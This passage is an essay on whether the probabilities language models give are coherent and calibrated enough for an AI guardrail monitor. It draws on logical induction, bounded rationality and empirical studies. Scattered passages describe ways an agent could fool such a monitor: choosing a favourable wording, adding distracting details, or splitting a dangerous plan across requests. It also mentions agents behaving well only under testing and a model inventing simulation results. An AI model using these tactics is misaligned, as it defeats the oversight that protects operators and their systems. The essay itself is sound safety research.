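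A logical inductor can be badly wrong on a day when its accuracy matters. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if two markets differ on only finitely many days, either both satisfy the logical induction criterion or neither does. If the company's monitor is a logical inductor, we can therefore change its credences on the day an agent proposes a dangerous script, so that it gives damage a credence of 0 and each of the five ways damage could happen a credence of 1. The altered monitor is still a logical inductor and will still be coherent in the limit, but its guardrail lets the script through. A theorem that assumes only the logical induction criterion therefore cannot rule out harm on a given day.

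The published algorithm is a specific logical inductor, and its construction limits each trader's gains on every day. The whole fund gains less than $1, and the rest of the fund, without trader k, loses at most $2, so trader k with budget b can never gain more than 3 × 2ᵏ⁺ᵇ dollars. For the hundredth trader on the list, with a budget of $1, that is about 7.6 × 10³⁰ dollars. The monitor's contradictory estimates for the file-deleting script were worth 1.7 cents to a bookmaker. An agent looking for a favourable wording needs only one contradiction of that size, and the bound allows more than 10³².

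Even for an agent that runs for ever, errors that vanish in the limit may not be small enough for Cohen and Hutter's proof about pessimistic agents, which needs each update to preserve the ratio between the weights of the bleak model and the true one. Suppose instead that, from the second update on, update number n reduces this ratio by a fraction 1/n. The error of each update tends to zero, but after 1,000 updates the ratio is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × 999/1,000, or one thousandth, of its original value, and it continues to fall towards zero. The proof would need errors to shrink fast enough for their sum to stay finite, and the theory of logical induction doesn't guarantee that they do.

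Guarantees about long-run averages are easier to support. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the monitor's average credence and the actual frequency of harm converge if an efficient program can work out the result of each earlier case before the monitor makes its next estimate. A company could use this result to limit how often scripts waste disk space over the years, since that harm is small and repairable, but not to protect a database that it can lose only once.

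### Later theories of bounded reasoning

Logical induction remains a standard reference, and *Math for AI safety* (2026) presents it as one answer to the problem of assigning probabilities to unproved statements. But a logical inductor only forms beliefs. It doesn't choose actions or decide which questions deserve its computing time.

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) starts from decisions, with an agent that faces one choice after another. In one example, the first option pays the value of the 10¹⁰⁰th binary digit of π, and the second pays 0.6 for certain. Standard decision theory tells the agent to calculate the digit and choose accordingly, but an agent with limited computing power can't do that. If the digits are unpredictable in practice, the agent should take the 0.6.

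The theory has the agent consult a set of hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and promises a reward. The agent also estimates its own reward each time. It must satisfy two conditions:

- In the long run, its estimates must not exceed its actual rewards on average.
- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must keep testing it by following its advice, and may go on rejecting it only if the rewards fall short of the promises by a total that grows without limit.

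An auction meets both conditions. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises for the right to choose, but it can't bid more than it has saved. The winner pays its bid and collects the actual reward. Hypotheses also receive a small regular allowance, which shrinks over time but adds up to infinity, so even a discredited hypothesis can eventually bid again. The auction needs only slightly more computing time than the hypotheses themselves.

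Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if one option always guarantees some reward, and the agent can efficiently identify that option, the agent's average reward will in the limit be at least the average guaranteed reward. The agent therefore avoids Dutch books in the long run. Its estimates don't have to be coherent, and it is an open question whether a modified version of the theory could make them coherent.

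The second condition is a problem for safety. The agent can test a hypothesis only by doing what it recommends. If a hypothesis recommends running unchecked scripts and keeps predicting high rewards, the agent has to keep running such scripts, even if only rarely. One disaster has no effect on a long-run average. Designers could leave dangerous hypotheses out of the set or put a guardrail around the agent, but then safety depends on the designers' judgement or on the guardrail's estimates.

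Another approach is to improve the estimates by reasoning about the particular case. A logical inductor gives weight to methods that have predicted well, so it needs a track record. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) instead studies estimates that rest on arguments short of a proof. It builds on a proposal by Paul Christiano and others to treat two quantities as independent until there is an argument that they are related. That assumption would suit the digit of the published number, where nobody has an argument for favouring a 7. It would be riskier for a guardrail, since two safeguards may share a weakness that no one has noticed.

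Oesterheld and colleagues argue that no theory can determine, for every problem, how a monitor should best use the ten seconds it has before a script runs. Bounded optimality, an older idea that Russell and Subramanian develop in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), is a less demanding standard. It requires only the best program among those that a given machine can run. Such a program could be safe at every moment without having coherent credences, or any credences at all, but the designers would have to find it, which is generally hard.

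## How coherent are the probabilities that language models give?

No program can be coherent about everything, so the question for a model in use is how large its contradictions are and where they occur. If a guardrail blocks actions with more than a 1% chance of harm, a contradiction of a hundredth of a percentage point will rarely matter, but one of five points could determine whether most actions are blocked. Researchers can measure contradictions without knowing the right answers, by comparing a model's answers with one another.

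Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, found that models' answers about related events often broke the laws of probability, with systematic errors much like people's. Later tests on newer models show how large the contradictions are.

### The distance from coherence

The guaranteed profit per dollar that Andrews and Sarkar use to measure incoherence also equals the distance from a model's probabilities to the nearest coherent set. This distance is the smallest d for which we can make the probabilities coherent by moving each one up or down by at most d.

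One model gave probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833 to two ranges of stock returns, but 0.8167 to a return in either range. The first two add up to 0.7833, which is 0.0334 less than the third. The smallest change that makes the three probabilities consistent is to raise each of the first two by 0.0111 and lower the third by 0.0111, which matches the bettor's profit of 1.1 cents per dollar.

At coherent prices, any set of bets has an expected profit of zero. If each of the model's prices is within d of a coherent price, the bettor's expected profit is at most d per dollar. A guaranteed profit can't exceed the expected profit, so it can't exceed the distance d. The minimax theorem of game theory implies that some set of bets does guarantee a profit of d per dollar.

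The same repair works for the monitor that gave damage a probability of 0.8% but gave the five ways it could happen a total of 2.5%. To close the 1.7-point gap, the repair raises the estimate for damage by 0.28 points and lowers each of the other five by the same amount. The probability of damage is then about 1.08%, so a guardrail with a 1% limit would block the script. The repaired estimates are consistent but may still be wrong.

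To measure this distance in real models, Andrews and Sarkar picked two stocks on each of 50 trading dates in late 2025, which gave 100 stock-days. For each stock-day, they showed a model the stock's last 60 daily returns, without naming the stock, and asked about the next day's return. They divided the possible returns into four ranges, which combine into 14 events, such as a return below zero. They asked each question in a new session, as if different users were asking. Across all their experiments, they collected 365,100 answers.

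The fifteen models included Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model, was the most coherent, with an average distance from coherence of 0.002, or 0.2 percentage points. Rounding explains very little of that distance, because the models gave four decimal places. On 6 of the 100 stock-days, GPT-OSS-120B was at least one percentage point from coherence. Mistral Small 3.2 was the least coherent, with an average distance of 0.199, so on a typical stock-day some of its answers would have to move by about 20 points to become coherent.

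Accuracy varied much less, with Brier scores ranging from 0.197 to 0.216. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0, so lower is better. One likely reason for the narrow range is that next-day returns are hard to predict, so even a perfect reasoner couldn't score much better than a mediocre one. The more coherent models also tended to be more accurate, with a correlation of 0.91 between the two rankings. However, some of the models may have seen the outcomes during training, which would distort their accuracy scores.

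Probabilities were less coherent when the questions had more logical connections. Andrews and Sarkar asked about two stocks and then added questions about all 16 combinations of their ranges, which raised the average distance by 0.0024. Extra questions can only increase this measure, because each answer is another chance for a contradiction. They therefore also compared sets of equal size. Sets that included all the joint events making up one of the single events were less coherent than sets that didn't include all of them for any single event. The difference was 0.001 for two stocks and 0.002 for two days. A monitor has to deal with many such connections, because damage to a server can depend on the script, the backup and the other programs that are running.

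A low distance from coherence also applies only to the events tested. GPT-OSS-120B's probabilities for 14 events about one stock were close to coherent, but they might not be if a fifteenth event were added.

Details around the question had a large effect on the coherence of GPT-OSS-120B, the only model on which Andrews and Sarkar tested them. They added short notes from the person asking, such as "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way". Most of these notes increased incoherence, and the worst increased it about tenfold. One of the worst mentioned a gut feeling that the probability was around 70%. The same note accompanied the questions about an event and its opposite, so a model that moved both answers towards 70% would give probabilities that add up to more than 100%. Telling the model the company's name also made it slightly less coherent, and adding a news headline made it much less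 so. An agent that wanted approval for a script could easily include details like these in its request.

Repeating the questions helped little, because 95% of the answers were identical across five attempts. Asking about all 14 events in one prompt removed nearly all the contradictions.

### One conversation or several

Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, found a similar effect with questions about politics, business and technology. They tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 2.5 32B on 30 scenarios, ten for each rule in this table. The table shows Gemini's answers, which came from separate conversations.

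| Rule | One question | Another question |
|---|---|---|
| Two descriptions of the same event get the same probability | At least 1,000 deaths in a conflict between India and Pakistan before 2027: 3% | A death toll in four figures from the same conflict before 2027: 10% |
| An event and its opposite add up to 100% | China blockades or quarantines Taiwan before September 2026: 35% | China does not do so: 88% |
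| An event is at least as probable as any event that implies it | Nvidia's stock closes below $150 on some day in 2026: 80% | It closes below $140 on some day in 2026: 90% |

For almost every combination of model and rule, the model broke the rule in more than half of the scenarios when each question was asked in a separate conversation. When the questions shared a conversation, Gemini broke a rule in 3 of the 30 scenarios and Gemma in 1.

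Any deviation, however small, counts as a violation in these rates. The researchers also allowed some randomness in the answers, so a model that gave one wording 30% and another 31% by chance would count as incoherent. The contradictions in the table are larger, between 7 and 23 points.

Filbry and colleagues conclude that the models can apply the rules but keep no common record across conversations. This is plausible, but a shared conversation may also make the task too easy. A model that can see its earlier answer of 35% only has to subtract it from 100% to answer the opposite question. If 35% was badly wrong, the second answer will be just as wrong, even though the two are coherent with each other.

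A company could still make its monitor more coherent by using a single prompt to ask about damage and all five ways it could happen. But someone would have to know which questions belong together, and an agent could split a dangerous plan into several requests that arrive on different days.

### Small models built to give probabilities

Some developers build small models that return probabilities instead of text, as Jev does. A moderation system can compare such a probability with a limit, as a guardrail does. In *JevBench*, Feng (2026) put 21 of these models through 12,000 tests covering 50 laws of probability and choice. A model passes a test if its answers are within 5 percentage points of what the law requires.

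Overall scores ranged from 56.5 to 83.9 out of 100. The models did worst on opposites, where none scored above 32.5. When Feng formed the opposite of a question by asking whether it was false that the answer was yes, only 7% of the pairs passed on average. A company whose guardrail asks "Is this script safe?" could therefore get very different decisions by asking "Is this script dangerous?" instead.

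Feng included a dummy model that ignored the text and gave every option the same probability. Its accuracy was no better than chance, but it scored 89.4 for coherence, higher than all 21 real models, so a developer who chose a monitor for coherence alone would choose the dummy. It missed a perfect score because some laws connect questions with different numbers of options. If we merge two of three options, the merged one should get 2/3, but the dummy gives it 1/2.

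### Newer models and hidden causes

The best results so far come from models released in the second half of 2026. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested seven models, including OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, on the law of total probability:

P(X) = Σ P(z) P(X | z), summed over every possible case z.

The proof for the off-switch game relies on the version of this law for expected values. In Potash's test, the model has to infer the cases from evidence. One type of item contains a source's report of a claim and a list of the source's past reports, some right and some wrong. Potash asked in separate sessions how likely the claim was, how likely the source was to be careful, and how likely the claim would be if the source were careful or careless. If a model's answers are 0.7 for the source being careful, 0.9 for the claim if the source is careful, and 0.5 for the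 claim if the source is careless, its direct answer for the claim should be 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.78.

GPT-6.1 Sol's direct answers differed from the results of this calculation by 1.5 percentage points on average, and Claude Opus 5.5's by 1.9 points. The median differences were 0.3 and 0.5 points. All seven models were almost perfectly coherent on artificial problems that stated every probability. They had more trouble when they had to turn words such as "usually" into numbers and combine several linked claims.

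Potash also asked some questions in three wordings, to separate random variation from contradictions that persist when the wording changes. The contradictions in Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 were the same size on average. Averaging several answers would remove much of GLM's, which changed direction with the wording, but wouldn't help with Gemini's, which kept the same direction. Potash found clear persistent contradictions in Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and small ones in GPT-6.1 Sol. Claude Opus 5.5 showed none, although the sample was too small to rule them out.

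In every model, larger contradictions went with larger errors. This is partly automatic, since two different answers to the same question can't both be right. A monitor could use contradictions as a warning sign even when nobody knows the true probability, but they would not show which answer to trust. When Gemini's answers conflicted, the value calculated from the parts was usually closer to the truth than the direct answer. For Haiku and DeepSeek, the calculated value had the larger average error. A guardrail that always used the calculated value would therefore do well with some models and badly with others. *Partition, Prompt, Aggregate* (2026) reports that estimates for a whole population were less accurate than totals built from the same model's estimates for its subgroups.

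Potash chose items whose true probabilities lay between 10% and 90%, while a guardrail with a 1% limit depends on much smaller ones. The study measures contradictions in log-odds, a scale on which a change from 1% to 2% is about as large as a change from 33% to 50%. Haiku's persistent contradictions averaged 0.35 on this scale. If they were as large for rare events, an estimate of 0.8% could just as well have been 1.1%, which would change the guardrail's decision. GPT-6.1 Sol's figure of 0.08 would raise 0.8% to less than 0.9%, still below the limit. Someone would have to test whether contradictions are this large for rare events.

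None of the researchers discussed here tested the strongest public models of late 2026, such as Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. These models may be even more coherent, but that is a guess.

### Updating on evidence

Credences can be coherent at every moment and still change in the wrong way when evidence arrives. Cohen and Hutter's proof about pessimistic agents requires every change to follow Bayes' rule exactly. In 2024, Falck, Wang and Holmes tested language models on simulated data, such as series of yes-or-no outcomes. *From Drift to Coherence* recounts that the models violated the martingale property, which requires the expected future credence to equal the present one.

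Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, asked whether larger models update better. They used models that had learned to predict text but had no further training. In one example, they measured how likely a model was to continue "My favourite author is" with Jane Austen or with William Shakespeare, before and after the speaker mentioned a preference for "social observers". They also measured how likely the model was to produce this remark after each author's name. Bayes' rule connects these numbers:

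posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is how many times as likely the remark is for an Austen reader as for a Shakespeare reader. Imran and colleagues compared the required change in log-odds with the actual change in 6,460 such cases. The correlation rose from 0.48 for a very small GPT-2 model to 0.74 for a 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5. Across all the models, it rose closely in line with the logarithm of model size.

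Updates can correlate highly with the required ones and still be the wrong size. Every model changed its odds too little, and even the Qwen model's changes in log-odds were only about 0.48 times the required ones. Suppose the server monitor's updates were too small by the same factor, and it saw a warning in the log that is 16 times as likely when the backup is out of date as when it is current. The warning should raise its credence in an outdated backup from 20% to 80%, but would raise it only to about 49%.

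The models in this study were small, and the probability a model assigns to a phrase may be a poor guide to what it would say if asked. Imran and colleagues warn against extrapolating to larger models or to models with further training.

Filbry and colleagues found that reasoning before answering brought models' probabilities much closer to the correct values. They invented proteins with known properties and gave the models every number needed to identify a sample from test results. In one example with four proteins, the correct probabilities after the first test were 96.7% for one protein, 3.3% for another and almost zero for the other two. Gemma 4 31B gave the two most likely proteins 64.3% and 35.7% without reasoning, but matched the correct probabilities to three decimal places when it reasoned first.

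Such errors accumulated over several tests. Without reasoning, all five models ended up assigning the right protein a probability at least 30 percentage points lower than an ideal Bayesian did. In a second task, the models guessed an animal from yes-or-no questions, and the researchers checked the models' credences against their own estimates of how likely each answer was. Reasoning helped here too, and Gemma 4 31B stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions.

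A harder version of the protein task has no formula for the answer, so a good solution needs a computer simulation. The table shows the probabilities that Gemini 2.5 Pro gave after two tests in one example.

| Protein | Correct | Reasoning only | Reasoning, with instructions not to simulate | Reasoning and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronocortin | 36.0% | 10.2% | 54.6% | 37.2% |
| Glycorectin | 21.6% | 0.8% | 45.4% | 21.4% |
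| Luminase | 16.2% | 4.3% | 0% | 14.8% |
| Somatoplexin | 26.1% | 84.7% | 0% | 26.6% |

Gemini correctly recognized that it needed a simulation. When it couldn't run code, it described a simulation anyway and made up the results. When the researchers told it not to simulate, it simplified the calculation and assigned zero probability to two proteins that together had a 42% chance. Once it could run code, it wrote a correct simulation, and the remaining differences were about as large as random sampling would produce.

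The zeros are the most worrying errors for a safety proof. Bayes' rule multiplies the old credence by a factor that depends on the evidence, so a credence of zero can never rise. A single shortcut like Gemini's could permanently rule out the bleak model that keeps a pessimistic agent cautious.

Reasoning also takes time. On the simpler problems, the models found the correct answer and then kept checking it for thousands of tokens (word fragments). A guardrail that has to approve each script within seconds may not have time for most of this reasoning.

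Real evidence is rarely as tidy as these test results, because several reports may share one source. Suppose the prior probability of damage is 50%, and three alarms, each right 65% of the time, all indicate damage. If their errors are independent, the probability of damage rises to 86%. If all three repeat the same sensor's reading, it rises only to 65%. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, gave four models 2,976 such problems, each with two sources and three reports per source. The prompts included how strongly the reports depended on one another, so each problem had an exact answer.

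The researchers also told the models to count each source only once. This rule is correct when a source's reports are copies but wastes evidence when they are independent. With independent reports, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the rule precisely, and their error rose by almost exactly the rule's own error, so their answers without the rule must have been nearly perfect. With copied reports, the rule made Claude Haiku 5.5 more accurate, which suggests that without the rule the model counted some evidence more than once.

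A user's opinion is evidence, but models can give it too much weight. In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) compared how far a model's probabilities moved when a prediction came from the user and when the same prediction came from someone else. They found that models shifted towards users in ways the evidence didn't justify. This usually increased the error of models that already overreacted to evidence, but it sometimes happened to bring models that underreacted closer to Bayes' rule. So an engineer who writes "I think this script is safe" may lower the monitor's estimate of harm by more than that opinion justifies.

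In *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026) compared several ways for models to take in evidence and measured how far each departed from Bayes' rule. Some were nearly Bayesian, while others looked like learned rules of thumb, which often led to better results on the tasks than exact Bayesian calculation. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models' assumptions about the world are wrong, in which case exact updating carries the errors into the answer.

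For example, the monitor's calculation assumes that an up-to-date backup triggers a warning only 5% of the time. If the true figure is 40%, a warning should raise the credence in an outdated backup from 20% to just 33%. An exact Bayesian update using the 5% figure raises it to 80%, while the sluggish monitor's 49% is closer to the correct 33%. Making the monitor exactly Bayesian would therefore satisfy the premise of a proof but make this estimate worse.

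### Do these numbers describe beliefs?

Nearly all of these tests use elicited probabilities, the numbers models give when asked. Atwell and colleagues call them "behavioral commitments" and don't assume that they match anything inside the model. Whether they match matters little for a guardrail, but a proof about an acting agent depends on whether the stated numbers also guide its choices.

In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's stated probabilities can explain its decisions. They gave GPT-5, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout descriptions of patients in four diagnostic tasks. In one session, each model stated the probability that a patient had a condition. In another, it received the same description and either diagnosed the condition, ruled it out or declined to decide. The researchers made no assumptions about which mistakes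 a model treated as worse.

If a model's stated probability reflects all the information the model uses, its decisions should not help predict who is ill once that probability is known. Suppose a model states a 30% probability of a condition for each of 100 patients but diagnoses it in only 20 of them. If those 20 turn out to be ill far more often than the other 80, the model must have based its decisions on information that the 30% did not reflect.

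Yamin and colleagues found such extra information in all 16 combinations of task and model (they ran GPT-5 with both high and minimal reasoning), but it was often of little use. Adding the decision to the stated probability reduced the error in predicting who was ill by 15% on average for Llama, and by about 5% or 6% for the other models. In several tasks, they detected no improvement.

Stated probabilities should also guide decisions, so a model that gives a higher probability of illness should lean more towards decisions that suit a sick patient. The decisions clearly followed this pattern in 9 of the 16 combinations. They clearly violated it in one, Llama's decisions about children with fever. The results for the other six were weaker but compatible with the pattern.

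Yamin and colleagues also checked whether each model's probabilities obeyed the law of total expectation. Models whose decisions matched their stated probabilities didn't necessarily do well on this check. A proof about an acting agent assumes both that the agent's credences are coherent and that it acts on them. These tests can show that a stated probability doesn't explain an agent's decisions, but they can't establish that the agent is honest. Yamin and colleagues note that a sophisticated agent could deliberately misreport its beliefs and still pass.

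A model may also lack a stable belief to report. In *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) told models to secretly choose one of ten numbers or objects and then answer yes-or-no questions about it. After each answer, they asked the model in a copy of the conversation which item it had chosen. Across GPT-4o, Seed-1.6, DeepSeek-v3.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the choice changed at least once in nearly every game. In the number game, GPT-4o's choice changed on 43% of turns, although its yes-or-no answers never contradicted one another.

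The models may never have made a choice. Since the choice was secret, the conversation contained no record of it, and each copy may have picked an item that fitted the answers so far. A choice in a game isn't a credence about the world, so this is only indirect evidence about beliefs. But a proof that tracks an agent's credences from one step to the next assumes that something carries over between steps, and an agent working through a long task can't rely on a number that isn't in its records.

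Writing a probability down may help prevent the drift. Luo and colleagues found that drift stopped being a problem when the chosen item was stated in the conversation, and Filbry and colleagues recommend that AI systems for scientific research keep an explicit record of their credences across conversations. An agent that maintains servers could keep a similar record and consult it before each action. Its operators could then check the record for contradictions, but they would still have to test whether the agent's decisions follow it.

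## Does good calibration make up for incoherence?

A company choosing a monitor might tolerate some contradictions if the monitor were well calibrated. For example, if the monitor gave each of many scripts a 2% chance of doing damage, about 2% of them would do damage.

The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort predictions into bins of similar probability, find the gap in each bin between the average probability and the fraction of predictions that came true, and average the gaps, giving larger bins more weight:

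ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |f_b − m_b|, summed over every bin b.

Here N is the number of predictions, n_b the number in bin b, f_b the fraction of those that came true and m_b their average probability. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.9 to each of 60 events, of which 48 happen, and 0.3 to each of 40 events, of which 12 happen. The gap between f_b and m_b is 0.1 in the first bin and zero in the second, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06. A common variant squares the gaps before averaging them, then takes the square root of that average.

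Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) point out in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* that a model has zero calibration error if its stated confidence in every answer equals its overall accuracy. For example, a model that answers 40% of questions correctly and gives every answer 40% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help users tell which answers to trust.

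### What a coherent forecaster expects

In 1982 the statistician Philip Dawid proved that a coherent Bayesian expects to be calibrated. Suppose a coherent forecaster gives a probability of rain each morning and learns each evening whether it rained, with rain counted as 1 and no rain as 0. Whatever happened on earlier days, the forecaster expects the difference between the day's outcome and the morning's probability to average zero. The differences therefore tend to cancel out, and the forecaster has a credence of 1 that, over an endless series of days, the gap between the average forecast and the frequency of rain will shrink to zero. The same is true of any endless subset of days chosen by a rule that uses only what the forecaster knows each morning, such as the days with a forecast of about 70%.

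The theorem requires the daily feedback. Suppose a coherent monitor assigns a 1% probability to hackers having sabotaged all 100 scripts, and a 99% probability to none of them doing damage. It therefore gives each script a 1% chance of doing damage. If it gets no feedback on what the scripts did, its estimates stay at 1%, even though its own beliefs imply that the frequency of damage will be either 0% or 100%.

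Dawid's theorem also describes only what the forecaster expects. A coherent monitor that is wrongly certain that no script does damage will still expect perfect calibration, even though its forecasts are miscalibrated.

Good calibration doesn't guarantee coherence. A model can be well calibrated and still give different probabilities for the same event depending on how someone words the question, because calibration only compares probabilities with outcomes.

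| Events | Answer in the first wording | Answer in the second wording | Events that happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 45 |
| The other 50 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 25 |

Both wordings have a calibration error of zero, since 70 of 100 is 70%, 45 of 50 is 90% and 25 of 50 is 50%. But the model gives every event two credences that differ by 0.2. For each of the first 50 events, a bettor can buy a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens from the model for 70 cents and sell it back for 90. For each of the other 50, the bettor can buy at 50 cents and sell at 70. The bettor makes $20 in total, whichever events happen.

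Anyone who can choose the wording can spoil the calibration. If they always pick the wording with the lower answer, the model gives 0.7 to the first 50 events, of which 90% happen. An agent that worded its requests this way could make a monitor understate the risk of harm, even though engineers who audited either wording alone would find it well calibrated. Dawid's theorem applies to such subsets, so a coherent forecaster who could tell the two groups apart would not expect 0.7 to be calibrated for both.

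The answers in both wordings average 0.7, as calibration requires. Kato (2026), in *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence*, proves that if every answer is calibrated, the averages of the answers must be coherent. So if the averages contradict each other, we can tell that some answers are miscalibrated without knowing the outcomes. For example, Jev's probabilities for three exclusive labels summed to 1.14 on average, so they can't all be calibrated if the test items were representative. Their average calibration error must then be at least 0.14 / 3, or about 0.047.

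Kato computed more powerful bounds of this kind for four predictors, including Jev, on two data sets. Seven of the eight combinations of predictor and data set met the criterion for a full test, and all seven had a calibration error above zero, with lower bounds between 0.029 and 0.194. But the size of a contradiction doesn't measure miscalibration. In the example with two wordings, the calibration error is zero even though the distance from coherence is 0.1 for every event.

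### How well calibrated are language models?

Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic found in 2022 that large models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 showed that the model was well calibrated on such questions when it had only learned to predict text, but less so after reinforcement learning.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, explain both halves of this pattern. A model learns to predict text by minimising a loss, which falls as the model gives more probability to the real text. If the model gave too much probability to the responses it rates as likely, scaling those probabilities down would lower the loss, so training tends to remove the error. Later training has other aims, and developers often judge the result with tests that give one point for a correct answer and nothing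 for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right then scores 0.1 points on average, more than "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined give no credit for "I don't know".

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes stating a confidence target t in each question and deducting t / (1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A correct answer earns 1 point, and abstaining earns 0. With a target of 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points. A model that is 80% sure would then average 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 points by answering, so it would do better to abstain.

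Leading models differ widely in how often they guess when they don't know the answer. The company Artificial Analysis measures this by asking models factual questions. Its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) gave rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) gave 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol and 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Even so, GPT-6.2 Astra answered more of the questions correctly than any other model except Claude Fable 5.2.

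These rates are not calibration errors, because a model could guess and still accurately state a confidence of 10%. But when researchers ask models for their confidence, the number they give is often far too high. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that on one set of factual questions, stated confidence had an average calibration error of 0.59 for ordinary models and 0.71 for models that reason before answering. A score based on the same models' internal attention patterns had errors of only 0.05 and 0.04, but it hardly separated right answers from wrong ones. A randomly chosen right answer scored higher than a randomly chosen wrong one only about 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The attention-based score's calibration was therefore close to the worthless kind that Matta and colleagues describe.

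Good calibration on one set of questions is also weak evidence of good calibration on another. In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) took 995 questions that a Qwen3 model had answered correctly 30 times out of 30. Measured by that consistency, the model's confidence was 100%, which matched its accuracy. When the researchers added misleading context, such as other agents agreeing on a wrong answer, accuracy fell to 33.8%. An agent's own description of its plan may similarly mislead a monitor that reads it.

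AI systems have done better at forecasting. The forecasting site Metaculus compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the professionals led by 0.26 points per question in the summer of 2026, which is too little to show that they were really better. In the second quarter of 2025 they had led by about 20 points. The score rewards both calibration and telling likely events from unlikely ones, so a bot can't do well by giving every question the same probability. But this result is for a team of the best bots, and a company's monitor may be a single, cheaper model.

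### Harms too rare to count

All this evidence comes from questions whose answers soon become known and from events that happen fairly often. Safety depends on events that should almost never happen, and calibration scores are not very informative about those. Matta and colleagues use 20 bins of equal width, a common choice, so estimates of 0.01% and 4% fall into the same bin. Suppose a monitor gives every script a 0.1% chance of doing damage, and 1% of them do. The monitor understates the risk tenfold, but its calibration error is 0.009, which looks excellent.

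Measuring the rate of harm directly takes many trials. Suppose the company claims that the scripts its monitor approves do serious damage at most once in 10,000 runs. At exactly that rate, the chance of seeing no such damage in n independent runs would be 0.9999ⁿ, which falls to 5% when n is about 30,000. The company therefore needs about 30,000 harm-free runs to support its claim at 95% confidence, or about 47,000 runs if one of them does serious damage.

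At 100 scripts a day, 30,000 runs take 300 days, and any update to the agent or the monitor in that time could change the rate. The runs may not be independent, since a single undetected flaw could cause many failures at once. An agent that behaves well only while engineers are testing it could also pass any number of trials.

Coherence can help here because it connects rare events with more common ones. Suppose a script can destroy the database only if the backup has failed. The probability of both is the probability of a failed backup times the probability that the script destroys the database given a failed backup. If each factor is at most 1 in 100, the product is at most 1 in 10,000. Engineers can support each factor at 95% confidence with about 300 trials in which nothing goes wrong, provided that they disable the backup on purpose for the second set and that this resembles a real failure.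 (Their confidence in the product is then at least 90%.)

A coherent monitor's estimate for the whole must equal the product of its estimates for the parts, so checking those estimates against evidence also checks its estimate for the whole. An incoherent monitor can estimate both parts accurately and still be badly wrong when the guardrail queries it about the database.

### Judging confidence by coherence

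Matta and colleagues propose to stop treating calibration as the main test of a model's confidence. They add tests of whether its confidences could come from one probability distribution and whether they stay the same when the wording changes. They keep calibration, together with the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones, as a third kind of test.

The confidence of a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters was measured in three ways. When the model stated its confidence in words, it almost always said it was nearly certain. When it gave several different answers to one question, its stated confidences added up to about 6, though the total should be no more than 1. Yet it did well on some of the other tests, because confidences that are all close to 1 rarely break a rule about products or rankings.

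A second method asked the model whether its answer was true and used the probability of "true", with similar results. The third took 16 answers to each question and used the share that agreed. This method was better calibrated and much better at separating right answers from wrong ones, but it exposed more contradictions. One test used two-step questions, such as where the director of a certain film was born. Telling the model who the director was should make the question easier, but doing so lowered its confidence in 31% of cases.

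Some of these cases may not be contradictions. Suppose the model is wrongly sure that the film's director was someone whose birthplace it knows well. When it learns the real director's name, it can coherently become less sure of the answer, because it has discovered a mistake. The 31% therefore probably overstates the model's incoherence. Using only 16 answers also adds some random error, although Matta and colleagues found more sensitivity to wording when they sampled more answers.

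They also compared related models on smaller samples of 200 questions, and the results support their view that calibration alone is a poor target. After further training on human feedback, one Llama model with 70 billion parameters became slightly better calibrated, with its calibration error falling from 0.365 to 0.325, but its confidence became useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. With a prompt to think step by step, a smaller model became better calibrated and more consistent with the product rule, but its sensitivity to wording hardly changed.

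If developers judged confidence by coherence alone, they would miss any false belief that fits the system's other beliefs. For example, a monitor that was certain of a false but consistent account would pass every coherence check.

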